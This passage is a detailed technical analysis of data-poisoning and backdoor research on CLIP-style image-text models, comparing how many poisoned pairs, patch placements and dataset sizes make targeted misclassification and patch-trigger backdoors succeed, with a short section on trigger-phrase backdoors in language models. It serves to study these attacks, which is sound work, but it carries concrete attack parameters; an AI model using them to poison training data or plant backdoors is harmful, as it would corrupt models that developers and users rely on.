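Thirty repetitions may not be essential. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with wrong or imprecise captions were still among the most strongly memorised when the model went through its data only once. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 35 poisoned pairs per target image, and half of its attacks were succeeding by the second epoch, after about 70 presentations of each target. Carlini and Terzis got a similar success rate, 40%, with 90 presentations. The two experiments differ in dataset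 size, captions and training settings, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

### The success rate on CC3M

In the conference version, Carlini and Terzis plot the success rate for 1 to 512 poisoned pairs. The only point on the CC3M curve that they state as a number is 40% for three pairs, which is the top-1 success rate in zero-shot classification. On YFCC-15M, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 pairs.

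Poisoning three pairs in CC3M raises the attack's success rate to about 400 times chance, though the attack still fails more often than it works. Fewer pairs can also have an effect; three is the number for which Carlini and Terzis quote a success rate.

Carlini and Terzis also tested the attack with a linear probe, which in the 2021 version was trained on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet images, about 50 per class. A probe doesn't use the text encoder, so it can help show which encoder the poisoning changed. If training had fitted the poisoned pairs by moving only the caption embeddings, the dog picture's embedding would still be near those of other dogs, and the probe would label it correctly.

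### Two pairs in 2021, three in 2022

The attack appears harder in the second version of the paper than in the first, because it uses one more pair and succeeds a third less often. Most of the difference probably comes from how Carlini and Terzis counted.

| | 2021 version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets tested | 2 to 512 pairs | 1 to 512 pairs |
| Headline budget | 2 pairs (0.00007%) | 3 pairs (0.0001%) |
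| Success rate at that budget | 60% | 40% |
| What counts as success | Attacker's label among the top five (apparently) | Attacker's label first |
| Rate expected by chance | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Every top-1 success is also a top-5 success, so the top-5 rate for any set of attacks is at least as high as the top-1 rate, and it can be much higher. For example, if the attacker's label ranks 1st, 1st, 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 30th, 200th and 700th after ten attacks, the top-5 success rate is 60% and the top-1 rate is 30%.

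This changes the apparent minimum number of poisoned pairs. If an attack counts as effective once it works more than half the time, the 2021 version suggests that two pairs are enough, while the conference version suggests that three are too few. Both conclusions can be right because they are about different outcomes. The top-5 figure matters mainly for a system that shows several suggestions or passes them to another program.

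The two versions don't give enough information to convert one measure into the other. Neither states both rates in its text for the same budget. Training a model also took about twice as much compute in the conference version, so the training runs probably differed too.

### Easy and hard targets

The 40% is an average over random images and labels, so an attacker targeting a particular photograph may have a higher or lower chance. At one extreme, every combination of image and label might succeed in 40% of training runs. At the other, two combinations in five might always succeed and the rest always fail. If each combination gets only one training run, both cases produce the same 40%. Telling them apart would require training many models on the same poisoned pairs and checking whether the same attacks kept failing.

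The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the choice of classes matters in a related attack. Yang, He and colleagues tried every combination of 20 classes in their image search experiment, each time linking captions about one class to pictures of another. The highest-ranked picture of the target class usually came about tenth in the search results, but it came considerably lower when the target class was "person". They attributed this to the fact that many pictures with other labels also contain people, such as a picture of a chair with someone sitting on it.

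Intuitively, the attack's difficulty should also depend on the image and the target label. A blurry picture of a dog that the model barely recognises should be easier to move to another label than a typical one, and a label that rarely occurs in the training captions is a poorly defined target. Carlini and Terzis report only the average, so their results don't show how much either factor matters.

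The average success rate of 40% does apply to an attacker who would accept any of several target images. If ten random images would serve equally well, the attacker can use three pairs for each, or 30 in total. The chance that at least one attack works is then 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, if the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance is lower if attacks in the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

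### Thirty-five pairs and the supply of captions

Yao and colleagues tested more poisoned pairs and better captions. Like Carlini and Terzis, they used a ResNet-50 image encoder, but they trained on a million pairs from either CC3M or YFCC-15M, for 10 epochs instead of 30. They targeted 24 random images, each with a random ImageNet class as its wrong label. On both datasets, success levelled off at about 35 poisoned pairs per image, or 0.0035% of the training set.

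That is where additional pairs stop helping much, so it isn't a minimum and doesn't contradict the result for three pairs. The maximum success rate depends on the captions. Yao and colleagues compared captions written by their own system with existing captions about the target class, which the method of Yang, He and colleagues reuses. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Yao and colleagues report.

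| Training pairs from | Reused captions | ToxicTextCLIP captions |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 95.8% (23 of 24) |
| YFCC-15M | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 91.7% (22 of 24) |

The difference on CC3M is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). On YFCC-15M it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. On CC3M it was 33.4% without an attack and 32.2% with the new captions.

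The rate for reused captions is surprisingly low compared with the 40% for three pairs. Yao and colleagues used more than ten times as many pairs in a third as much data, yet more than a third of the attacks failed. With only 24 targets, the 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 79%, and shorter training may have lowered the rate. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who also trained on a million pairs, succeeded with 15 of 16 targets using 50 pairs each. A success rate measured in one training set-up evidently doesn't hold in another, even with a similar number of poisoned pairs.

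Yao and colleagues also come closest to testing whether variety helps. Among the captions their system produced, the least varied sets succeeded on 18 of 24 targets (75%) and the most varied on 23 (95.8%). In the least varied sets, 56% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% in the most varied. Carlini and Terzis predicted a difference in this direction, but five more successes out of 24 could still be luck (p ≈ 0.10 if the two sets of trials are independent).

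Many labels have few varied captions. Yao and colleagues found that more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 suitable captions in a corpus of one million. An attacker who relies on existing captions can therefore reach the 35-pair plateau only for some labels, unless the corpus is larger or the captions repeat. This shortage constrains a three-pair attack much less.

The shortage also affects how to read the upper end of the CC3M curve. If CC3M has about the same mix of captions, a class with fewer than 30 suitable captions per million has fewer than about 90 in the whole dataset. An attack with 512 pairs on such a class would have to use each caption at least five times on average. The largest attacks on the curve therefore mostly repeat captions, and the success rate might have risen further if each extra pair had used a new one.

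## Patch-trigger backdoors with 300 pairs in three million

In the conference version of Carlini and Terzis's paper, poisoning 300 pairs in CC3M, or 0.01% of the training set, planted a backdoor that succeeded about 50% of the time against a zero-shot classifier. They needed only three pairs to get one chosen image misclassified about 40% of the time. The backdoor needs more pairs because it has to work on images outside the training set.

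### One patch on many pictures

To build the poisoned pairs, the attacker pastes the same patch on a few hundred unrelated pictures and gives each a caption about the target label. If the label is "basketball", a patched photo of a kitchen gets one basketball caption and a patched photo of a beach gets another. As written, the formula given earlier pairs every picture with every caption, so 300 pictures and 300 captions would make 90,000 pairs. In the *Better Safe than Sorry* experiments, each patched picture instead gets only one caption, drawn at random from those about the target label.

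The pictures can come from anywhere. In their paper on defending CLIP, Yang and colleagues used 150 random pictures from CC3M's validation set. Bansal and colleagues instead patched 1,500 pictures already in the training set and replaced their captions, which requires more access than Carlini and Terzis assume.

Because the attack uses random pictures, the patch is the only feature that reliably predicts a basketball caption. Suppose that 1% (an invented figure) of the three million pictures in CC3M show a dog. About three of the 300 poisoned pictures will then show one, so the attack gives a basketball caption to only three of about 30,000 dog pictures, or 0.01%. The percentage is about the same for kitchens, beaches and anything else that occurs in ordinary pictures. But the patch comes with a basketball caption every time, as long as no clean picture happens to contain it.

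Bansal and colleagues also put the patch on 1,500 pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, the attack's target label, and left the captions unchanged. A model could match most of these pictures to their captions by recognising the bananas and ignoring the patch. The backdoor succeeded on 83.6% of test pictures, compared with 99.9% when the attack used random pictures and new captions. Each figure appears to come from a single model, so chance may account for some of the gap.

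The same principle works with text. Yao and colleagues built a backdoor that makes any search containing a trigger text return pictures of the target class. They added the trigger to captions about many other classes and paired these captions with various pictures of the target class. They explain that the captions had to be varied and unrelated to the target so that the model would associate the pictures with the trigger and not with the rest of the caption.

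### Memorising the pictures or learning the patch

A model can fit the poisoned pairs by memorising each patched picture with its caption, without learning the backdoor. That would be enough for a targeted attack but doesn't help a backdoor attacker.

Models fit the poisoned pairs quickly. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that when 0.01% of the training set is poisoned, the poisoned pairs are indistinguishable from clean ones after a single epoch. But this was observed on training pairs, so it doesn't rule out that the model merely memorised them.

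Learning the patch becomes easier than memorising the pictures when the patch appears on many of them. With three poisoned pairs and 30 epochs, each patched picture appears 30 times in training and the patch appears 90 times, so memorising three pictures is probably not much harder than learning one patch. With 300 pairs, each picture still appears 30 times, but the patch appears 9,000 times, and the model can learn one rule that covers every pair instead of memorising 300 separate exceptions.

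Yang and colleagues' account of training helps explain why these repetitions add up. Each pair produces a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights have to change to lower the loss. Pairs from the same category resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions and together produce a large change. A poisoned pair resembles no category of clean pairs, so their gradients add little to its own. But the 300 patched pairs share a patch and a caption topic. The parts of their gradients that depend on these shared features should therefore add up as they do for an ordinary category, while the parts that depend on whether an image shows a kitchen or a beach mostly should not.

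Yao and colleagues found fewer than 30 suitable captions per million for more than half of the ImageNet classes. In CC3M, 300 poisoned pairs are 100 per million, so if CC3M has a similar mix of captions, the model gets more examples of the patch than of most ImageNet classes. The patch also looks the same every time, unlike dogs or basketballs.

### The success rate in 32 models

Carlini and Terzis tested different numbers of poisoned pairs, from 150 to 1,500, and trained 32 models for each number. With 300 pairs, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

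The precision of the 50% figure depends on how the attack performed in each model. In the least favourable case, the patch either worked or failed completely in each one, so 50% means 16 successes in 32 trials, and the 95% interval by Wilson's method is 34% to 66%. If instead every model mislabelled some of the patched pictures, and this share had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, the interval would be about 43% to 57%. Yang and colleagues describe the original paper's success rate as the fraction of the 32 models that the attack poisoned, which corresponds to the wider interval, but they are discussing the targeted attack, not the backdoor.

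In the text, Carlini and Terzis give their lowest poisoning rate as 0.0005%, which would be 15 pairs in CC3M, but their graph starts at 150 pairs, or 0.005%. The figure in the text most likely has one zero too many, because the highest rate they give, 0.05%, does match the graph's 1,500 pairs.

The hundredfold gap between the two attacks is approximate because the targeted attack works 40% of the time and the backdoor 50%, and both rates have wide margins of error. At equal success rates, the ratio might be somewhat above or below 100.

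### Zero-shot classifiers and linear probes

Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could fool a zero-shot classifier even when it did not fool a linear probe, but they did not explain why. This is odd because both classifiers use the same image embeddings, so a patch that changes an image's embedding should affect both.

It also conflicts with *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), which states as a general rule that linear probes inherit a backdoor from the model underneath. *BadEncoder* (2021) does describe an attack on CLIP that had high success rates against both zero-shot classifiers and classifiers trained on labelled images. But that attacker fine-tunes the image encoder directly, for 200 epochs, which gives far more control over the embeddings than only adding pairs to the training data.

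One possible explanation is that training changes both encoders. Training can match patched pictures with basketball captions by moving the pictures' embeddings towards the captions, but it can also move the captions' embeddings towards the patch. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three numbers, which stand for dogs, basketballs and the patch, and that training on the poisoned pairs has given the basketball description the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), while the dog description has (1, 0, 0).

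| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to the dog description | Similarity to the basketball description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Basketball | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dog with the patch | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The zero-shot classifier labels the patched dog "basketball" and labels both ordinary pictures correctly. A linear probe trains on ordinary labelled pictures, whose third number is always zero, so it learns nothing about the patch. It classifies the patched dog by its first two numbers, 0.6 and 0, and labels it "dog".

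In this example, the embeddings of the patched pictures have moved close to that of the basketball description but no closer to those of real basketball pictures. Researchers could check whether this happens in practice by comparing the embeddings of patched pictures with those of real pictures of the target class.

The backdoor may remain despite the probe's result. A linear probe leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the same model could still mislabel patched pictures if someone later used it for zero-shot classification. Bansal and colleagues removed a backdoor by fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean labelled pictures, which changes the embeddings.

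### Where to put the patch

The attacker can put the patch in the same place on every poisoned picture or in a different place each time. Carlini and Terzis compared the two in the 2021 version. They tested five amounts of poisoned data, from 75 pairs (0.0025%) to 1,500 (0.05%), and trained eight models for each combination of amount and placement, 80 in all. They measured the backdoor z-score, which rises as the embeddings of different patched pictures become more similar.

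They expected a fixed position to work better because the patch would be easier to learn, and with 75 poisoned pairs it did. Always putting the patch in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, although the score dropped if the test pictures had the patch somewhere else. Putting the patch in random positions in the poisoned pictures gave a z-score close to zero.

Above about 300 pairs, random placement overtook keeping the patch in the corner, because additional pairs helped a great deal when the patch's position varied but only slightly when it was fixed. Random placement also made the backdoor work equally well wherever the patch was on the test picture. Carlini and Terzis describe the improvement as orders of magnitude. Since z-scores in their example model can't exceed about 6.6, this makes sense only in comparison with a score near zero.

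A rough calculation suggests why random placement needs more pairs. A 224 × 224 pixel image can be divided into a grid of 196 patch-sized squares. If each patch landed exactly on one of these squares at random, 75 patches would cover about a third of them, 300 nearly four fifths, and 1,500 practically all. The image encoder applies the same filters across the whole image, so it doesn't need an example for every position, but 75 pairs give it very few examples for any part of the image.

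That doesn't explain why random placement ends up more effective. Perhaps a model learns the patch's pattern more thoroughly when it can't also rely on a fixed position. Carlini and Terzis call the effect surprising but do not test an explanation.

The choice matters because an attacker who edits image files can always put the patch in the same corner, but someone who puts a sticker on a real object can't control where it will appear in a photograph. At 75 pairs, the backdoor is therefore of little use for physical stickers. For their 150-pair backdoor, Yang and colleagues always put the patch in the top left corner, in both the poisoned and the test images.

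Carlini and Terzis tested different patch sizes, using 75 poisoned pairs and eight models per size. A 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch, about 0.03% of the image, began to work. The z-score was significantly higher at 16 × 16 pixels. Larger patches brought no significant improvement, and the score may have fallen at 32 × 32 pixels.

### From 150 pairs to 300

Carlini and Terzis gave 150 pairs (0.005%) as their headline figure for backdoors in 2021, and 300 (0.01%) in the conference version. The figure rose because they used a stricter test, not because the attack had become harder. The 2021 version measured backdoors only by the z-score, which shows whether patched pictures have similar embeddings. The conference version measured how often a zero-shot classifier gave the attacker's label.

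At the same poisoning rate, the z-score makes the backdoor look much stronger than the success rate does. In the 2021 version's example, a model with 0.01% of its training data poisoned had a z-score of about 5, near the maximum. In the conference version, poisoning the same fraction gave a success rate of only about 50%.

Several things could explain the difference between these results. The example may come from a model in which the attack worked unusually well, and training probably differed between the versions. Patched pictures may also form a tight cluster that isn't always closest to the description of the target label. This last possibility casts the most doubt on the z-score, which is the only measure behind the 2021 results on placement and patch size. Those results are reasonable evidence about which settings make the patch easier to learn, but not about how many pictures would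 change label.

### What a minimum means for a backdoor

Later papers often quote poisoning budgets without a success rate. Yang and colleagues and *Better Safe than Sorry* both state that poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough for a successful backdoor. Bansal and colleagues write that 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million can produce one, although their main experiments use 1,500. In the 2021 placement experiment, 75 pairs had a clear effect only when the patch was in a fixed position, with a z-score of 2.5.

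A simple model shows how a patch can have that much effect on the embeddings and still change few labels. Suppose that the embedding of a patched picture is proportional to

$$
c+\beta v
$$

where:

- $c$ is the embedding of the picture without the patch, with length 1;
- $v$ is a direction associated with the target label, also with length 1 and at right angles to $c$;
- $\beta$ is the weight of the patch relative to the rest of the picture.

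If $c$ matches the description of the picture's true class as well as $v$ matches the description of the target class, the label changes when $\beta$ exceeds 1. If two ordinary pictures have a similarity of 0.1, as in Carlini and Terzis's example, two patched pictures have a similarity of

$$
\frac{0.1+\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}
$$

The z-scores below use the standard deviation from the same example, about 0.136.

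| Weight of the patch, $\beta$ | Similarity of two patched pictures | Z-score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | True class |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.3 | True class |
| 0.78 | 0.44 | 2.5 | True class |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.3 | Tie |
| 1.76 | 0.78 | 5.0 | Attacker's label |

At a z-score of 2.5, patched pictures are much more similar to each other than ordinary pictures are, but the patch still has less influence than the rest of the picture, so a typical picture keeps its label. In reality the change would be gradual, because some pictures are easier to recognise than others. The model also overestimates the backdoor's success at a z-score of 5, where it predicts that nearly every patched picture changes label.

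With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the trigger can almost completely outweigh the rest of the picture. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 pictures with copies that carried a trigger. They used a nearly invisible trigger called Blended instead of a patch. The average cosine similarity between a picture and its copy was 0.80 in a clean model and 0.19 in the backdoored model, which gave the target label to about 99% of pictures with the trigger. In the simple model, a similarity of 0.19 means the trigger has about five times the weight of everything else in the picture.

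For CC3M, 75 pairs are enough for a measurable effect on the embeddings under favourable conditions, and 300 are enough for a success rate of about 50%, so there is no single number at which a backdoor starts to exist. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work reliably would need to plan for more than 300 pairs, especially if the 50% means that it fails completely in half of the models.

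## Whether the count or the fraction matters: dataset size and model size

In a dataset of 3 million pairs, three poisoned pairs are enough for the targeted attack and 300 for the backdoor. Whether a larger dataset would take more depends on how clean data affects the attacks. Under the fraction hypothesis, an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, so a dataset of 400 million pairs would take 400 poisoned pairs for the targeted attack and 40,000 for the backdoor. Under the count hypothesis, three and 300 would still be enough, regardless of how many clean pairs are added.

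One person could post 300 pictures online in a day or two, but 40,000 would take some automation. Collecting more clean pairs would help protect a model if the fraction matters, because they dilute the poison. If the count matters, more data doesn't help and may even make the attack easier, because a larger collection draws on more websites.

### Repetition and forgetting

A simple model of training shows what each hypothesis assumes. Let $s$ be the strength of the association the attacker wants, from 0 to 1. Suppose that each time the model trains on a poisoned pair, $s$ covers a share $a$ of its remaining distance to 1, and that a share $r$ of this strength survives the clean training before the next poisoned pair. Immediately after the $n$th poisoned presentation, the strength is

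$$
s_n=\frac{a\,(1-q^n)}{1-q},\qquad q=r(1-a)
$$

where:

- $n$ is the number of poisoned pairs times the number of epochs, so it depends on the count;
- $r$ depends on how much clean data lies between one poisoned pair and the next, so it depends on the fraction.

If the model forgets nothing, $r$ is 1 and the strength is $1-(1-a)^n$, which depends only on the count. If it forgets a noticeable amount each time, the strength levels off at $a/(1-q)$, a limit set by the fraction. Repeating the same data for more epochs doesn't raise this limit. With an invented value of 0.02 for $a$, 90 presentations bring the strength to 0.84 if the model forgets nothing, but only to 0.29 if it loses 5% between presentations.

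With three poisoned pairs in CC3M and batches of 1,024, the model trains on about 980 batches between poisoned pairs. With three in a dataset of 400 million, it would train on about 130,000. The count hypothesis can therefore hold only if the effect of a single poisoned pair largely survives 130,000 batches of clean training.

### Shrinking CC3M

Carlini and Terzis tested the effect of dataset size on the backdoor. Training on larger datasets would have cost too much, so they trained on subsets of CC3M as small as 50,000 pairs and kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed at 300 or 75. They always put the patch in the upper left corner, trained eight models for each configuration and measured the backdoor z-score.

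With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was just as high for training sets of up to about a million pairs, but fell at two and three million. That fall was the only statistically significant change in the experiment.

| Training pairs | 75 poisoned pairs | 300 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15%, high z-score | 0.6%, high z-score |
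| 1 million | 0.0075%, high z-score | 0.03%, high z-score |
| 2 million | 0.00375%, lower z-score | 0.015%, high z-score |
| 3 million | 0.0025%, lower z-score | 0.01%, high z-score |

Carlini and Terzis suggest that once an attacker has inserted "enough" poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. On this reading, 300 pairs are enough but 75 are too few.

But the results fit a threshold in the fraction equally well. The z-scores are high in every setting in the table with a poisoned fraction of at least 0.0075% and lower in every setting with a fraction of at most 0.00375%. With 300 pairs, the fraction never falls below 0.01%, so the experiment didn't test 300 pairs at the fractions where 75 pairs became less effective. That test would need a dataset of 8 to 12 million pairs. Training eight models on 12 million pairs would take nearly 4,000 GPU-hours at the same rate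 as training on YFCC-15M.

The results for 75 pairs rule out the strictest form of the count hypothesis, at least for the z-score, because the backdoor became weaker when the amount of clean data grew and the count stayed the same. The number of pairs needed for a high z-score must therefore have risen from at most 75 at one million training pairs to more than 75 at two million, but the size of the increase is unknown. An increase from 70 to 80 would mean the count hypothesis is nearly right, while an increase from 70 to 140 would match the fraction hypothesis.

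With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor's z-score hardly changed as the training set grew sixtyfold, from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. An average batch contains six poisoned pairs at the smallest size, but only about one batch in ten contains any at the largest.

However, the z-score is already close to its maximum in this range, so it can't show much about dilution. The success rate, about 50% on the full CC3M, could be much higher with a smaller dataset, or start to fall as the dataset grows, without any visible change in the z-score.

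Models trained on the smallest datasets are also probably very weak classifiers, because at 50,000 pairs, 30 epochs amount to only about 1,500 batches. The z-score can still be computed, since it compares embeddings and doesn't use labels. But the calculation divides by the spread of similarities among ordinary images, which may change with the amount of training data.

Eight models per point are enough to detect small differences only when all eight behave alike. If the scores range from 5.1 to 5.9, as they did for full-size models in a related experiment, the average is accurate to within about 0.2. If the backdoor works in only half of the models, the average could be off by about two points. The experiment is therefore least precise near a threshold, where models are most likely to differ.

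### A fixed count of 1,500

Bansal and colleagues trained three models with 1,500 poisoned pairs each, using training sets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs from CC3M. The poisoned fractions were about 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.05%, and the attack success rate was about 99% or higher for all three models.

This experiment shows that 1,500 poisoned pairs are plenty at all three dataset sizes, but it doesn't test whether the minimum number needed changes with size. The attack remained just as successful when the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of six, which is consistent with the count hypothesis. However, even the lowest fraction was five times the 0.01% at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success, and with success already near 100%, a higher fraction had almost no room to improve it.

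The backdoors differed more when Bansal and colleagues tried to remove them. Their CleanCLIP defence, which fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean image-caption pairs, left an attack success rate of 24.66% in the model trained on 500,000 pairs and lower rates in the models trained on more data. They attribute the difference to the first model's higher poisoning fraction. If they are right, the three backdoors were not equally strong, even though they had worked almost equally well before the fine-tuning. But the first model had also learned from less clean data, which could have made it harder to repair.

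Supervised fine-tuning on labelled images brought the success rate close to zero at all three sizes, so the fraction didn't affect every kind of repair.

Yang and colleagues assume that dilution matters for the targeted attack too. They write that poisoning their set of one million pairs gives a higher success rate than poisoning the set of 3 million that Carlini and Terzis used. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they trained on only one dataset size.

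### A fixed rate and a growing dataset

Yao and colleagues did the reverse experiment on both CC3M and YFCC, keeping the poisoning rate constant and varying the size of the dataset. Their graphs have marks at 500,000, 1 million and 1.5 million pairs. If only the fraction mattered, the success rate should have been the same at every size.

They report that attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off. They take this as support for the idea, which they credit to Carlini and Terzis, that the quantity of poison drives the attack. If they used their usual 35 pairs per target image for every million training pairs, each target would have had about 18 poisoned pairs in the smallest dataset and 53 in the largest.

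The simple model of forgetting predicts the same pattern. At a fixed fraction, $r$ stays constant while $n$ grows with the dataset, so the association becomes stronger and then levels off at $a/(1-q)$. A fraction of poison that works in a large dataset may leave a tiny one with too few poisoned pairs for a CLIP-style model to learn the association.

This is fairly weak evidence against the strict fraction hypothesis. Yao and colleagues plot the results without giving the values, the dataset sizes differ only by a factor of three, and the targeted attack has just 24 target images. If the number of epochs stays the same, more data also means more training steps, so part of the increase may come from better-trained models rather than the additional poison. The plateau doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned pairs is enough for larger datasets, because that number was still growing along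 with the clean data. Showing this would require keeping the number of poisoned pairs constant while adding clean ones.

### Fifteen pairs in 15 million

Carlini and Terzis also tested YFCC-15M, a dataset five times larger than CC3M, but only with the targeted attack. With 15 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. They write that poisoning a model trained on YFCC-15M "isn't much harder" than poisoning one trained on CC3M.

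| | CC3M | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 3 | 15 |
| Share of the training set | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Presentations of the target in 30 epochs | 90 | 450 |
| Success rate | 40% | 20% |

By these numbers, the attack looks considerably harder on YFCC-15M, where the attacker used five times as many pairs and succeeded half as often. As a rough guide, if every poisoned pair added the same independent chance of success, reaching 40% on YFCC-15M would take about 34 pairs, which is 11 times as many as on CC3M but still very few in absolute terms. The real curve may well have a different shape, and the remark may refer to the whole range of budgets that Carlini and Terzis plotted, up to 512 pairs.

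The drop in success rate from 40% to 20% doesn't fit either hypothesis. With the same fraction of poisoned pairs but five times as many of them, the fraction hypothesis predicts 40% and the count hypothesis predicts more. Any combination of the two also predicts at least 40%, as long as adding poisoned pairs at a constant fraction doesn't reduce success, so dilution alone can't explain the drop.

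The difference between the two rates might be due to chance. If each rate came from 32 independent trials, they would correspond to about 13 and 6 successes, and that difference isn't significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.10 by Fisher's exact test). With several target images per model, the difference would be harder to dismiss, but it isn't clear how many there were.

The datasets also differ in their captions. YFCC's are titles and descriptions written by the people who uploaded the photographs, whereas the makers of CC3M cleaned its captions and replaced specific names with general terms. The captions that Carlini and Terzis found by searching for the target label could therefore be less useful in YFCC. For example, a title containing the word "basketball" might name an event without describing the picture.

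Yao and colleagues compared CC3M and YFCC at the same size, a million pairs each. For their backdoors with text triggers, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs on CC3M, or 75 to 250 on YFCC, were enough to bring a picture of the target class into the top search results more than 80% of the time. They suggest that YFCC's noisier data makes it harder for the model to learn false associations. However, their targeted attacks had similar success rates on both sources, so noisy captions may not explain why the success rate halved for Carlini and Terzis.

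The two experiments also differ in how closely the target images resemble the training data. Carlini and Terzis took the targets from CC3M's validation set in both, so they come from the same source as the training images when the model learns from CC3M, but not when it learns from YFCC. This mismatch could make it easier or harder to get the YFCC model to misclassify them.

Finally, the network was the same size for both datasets. A ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M has to fit five times as many pairs with the same number of parameters, so it may have less capacity to memorise an individual picture. A developer with 15 million pairs might well choose a larger network, which might make the attack work better.

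A cleaner test would train models on random subsets of YFCC-15M, with the same target images, captions and number of poisoned pairs at each size. Carlini and Terzis made that kind of comparison with CC3M, but only for the backdoor. Their evidence on dataset size therefore comes from the backdoor attack below 3 million pairs and from targeted misclassification above that.

### Larger models are easier to backdoor

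Developers usually train larger models when they have more data, so Carlini and Terzis also varied model size, again by making the model smaller.

| Model size | Backdoor z-score |
|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | The backdoor never took hold |
| 5 million parameters | Sometimes 0.3, sometimes 5.4 |
| 30 million parameters | Always between 5.1 and 5.9 |

At 5 million parameters, some training runs produced models that hardly learned the backdoor and scored close to zero, while others produced models that learned it almost completely and scored as high as a full-size model. An average score of about 3 would misleadingly suggest that the models had half-learned it.

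A likely reason is that a small model has limited capacity and mostly learns the features that lower the loss most. Detecting dogs helps with thousands of pairs, while detecting the patch helps only with the few hundred the attacker added. A larger model can learn both. Carlini and Terzis don't test this explanation. Their larger models were also more accurate, so they can't tell whether the backdoor depends on the number of parameters or on how well the model learns in general.

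The steady scores at full size also help interpret the backdoor's 50% success rate on CC3M. If each full-size model had only an even chance of learning the backdoor, the chance of eight high scores in eight models would be 1 in 256. The backdoor is therefore probably present in nearly every full-size model but works on only some pictures. This assumes that the model-size experiment used about 300 poisoned pairs, which Carlini and Terzis do not state. Patched pictures may also cluster near the wrong description in some models.

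If larger models learn from fewer examples, a larger model could offset the dilution of poisoned pairs in a larger dataset. The number of poisoned pairs needed might then stay roughly constant as developers scale up both, but it would rise if they added data without enlarging the model. Carlini and Terzis did not vary dataset size and model size together, and they tested no model with more than about 30 million parameters.

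### The near-constant count in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction fell about twentyfold with little effect on the attack. This makes it more plausible that the count matters rather than the fraction, but it doesn't establish that for CLIP-style models. A poisoned document contains the exact text that the attacker wants the model to produce, much like a wrong label in supervised learning, whereas a CLIP-style model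 can fit a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. The contrastive loss also compares each pair with all the others in its batch, so clean data competes with the poison more directly. The numbers aren't comparable either, because an average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), which gave the model many more predictions to learn from than a single caption does. Souly and colleagues also caution that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behaviour might take more poisoned data.

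The answer may also depend on the kind of damage the attacker wants to do. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), also about language models, treats the decline in their general quality as a function of the poisoning rate. A backdoor can depend on a nearly constant count even if general quality depends on the fraction, because a backdoor is a narrow rule that clean data rarely contradicts. Clean images almost never contain the attacker's patch, so the same could be true of CLIP-style models. In a targeted attack, by contrast, clean pairs with similar images counteract the poison, so dilution might matter more than it does for a backdoor.

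There doesn't seem to be a 2026 experiment that varies the count and the fraction independently for CLIP-style models. A useful one would add 25 poisoned pairs to a million pairs from CC3M, which gives the same fraction, 0.0025%, as adding 75 to the full dataset. Carlini and Terzis measured a z-score of 2.5 for the 75 pairs with the patch in a fixed position. If 25 pairs in a million gave about the same score, the fraction alone would explain the result. A much lower score would mean that the count matters as well. Training eight models on a million pairs would take only about 270 GPU-hours.

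## The test on 400 million pairs

As part of their work on expired web domains, Carlini and colleagues tested targeted attacks on LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times the size of CC3M. They replaced 1,000 images for each target and trained one model. The model gave six of ten target images the attacker's label, and a safety filter based on its embeddings flagged about nine of ten harmless images as unsafe.

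Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who controls images and captions, but someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images. The experiment therefore tested both whether the attack still works with 400 million pairs and whether it works with captions the attacker didn't write. Carlini and colleagues chose images on domains that were for sale and replaced them in their own copy of the dataset, so they didn't serve poisoned images to anyone.

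### Twenty attacks in one model

The image encoder was a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that splits each picture into squares of 32 × 32 pixels and processes them much as a language model does words. Carlini and colleagues trained it with OpenCLIP for 32 epochs, in batches of 3,072 pairs, on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Those 32 epochs amount to about 13 billion pairs, roughly 140 times as many as 30 epochs on CC3M. To save money, they planted all the attacks in a single model.

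Ten of the attacks tried to make a model give an image the wrong ImageNet label. Carlini and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs for each label (their example is "apple") whose captions contained the label and whose images were on domains for sale. They then replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated image. As in the original attack, the model trains on one image with many captions about the wrong label, but here other people had written the captions for the images that were replaced.

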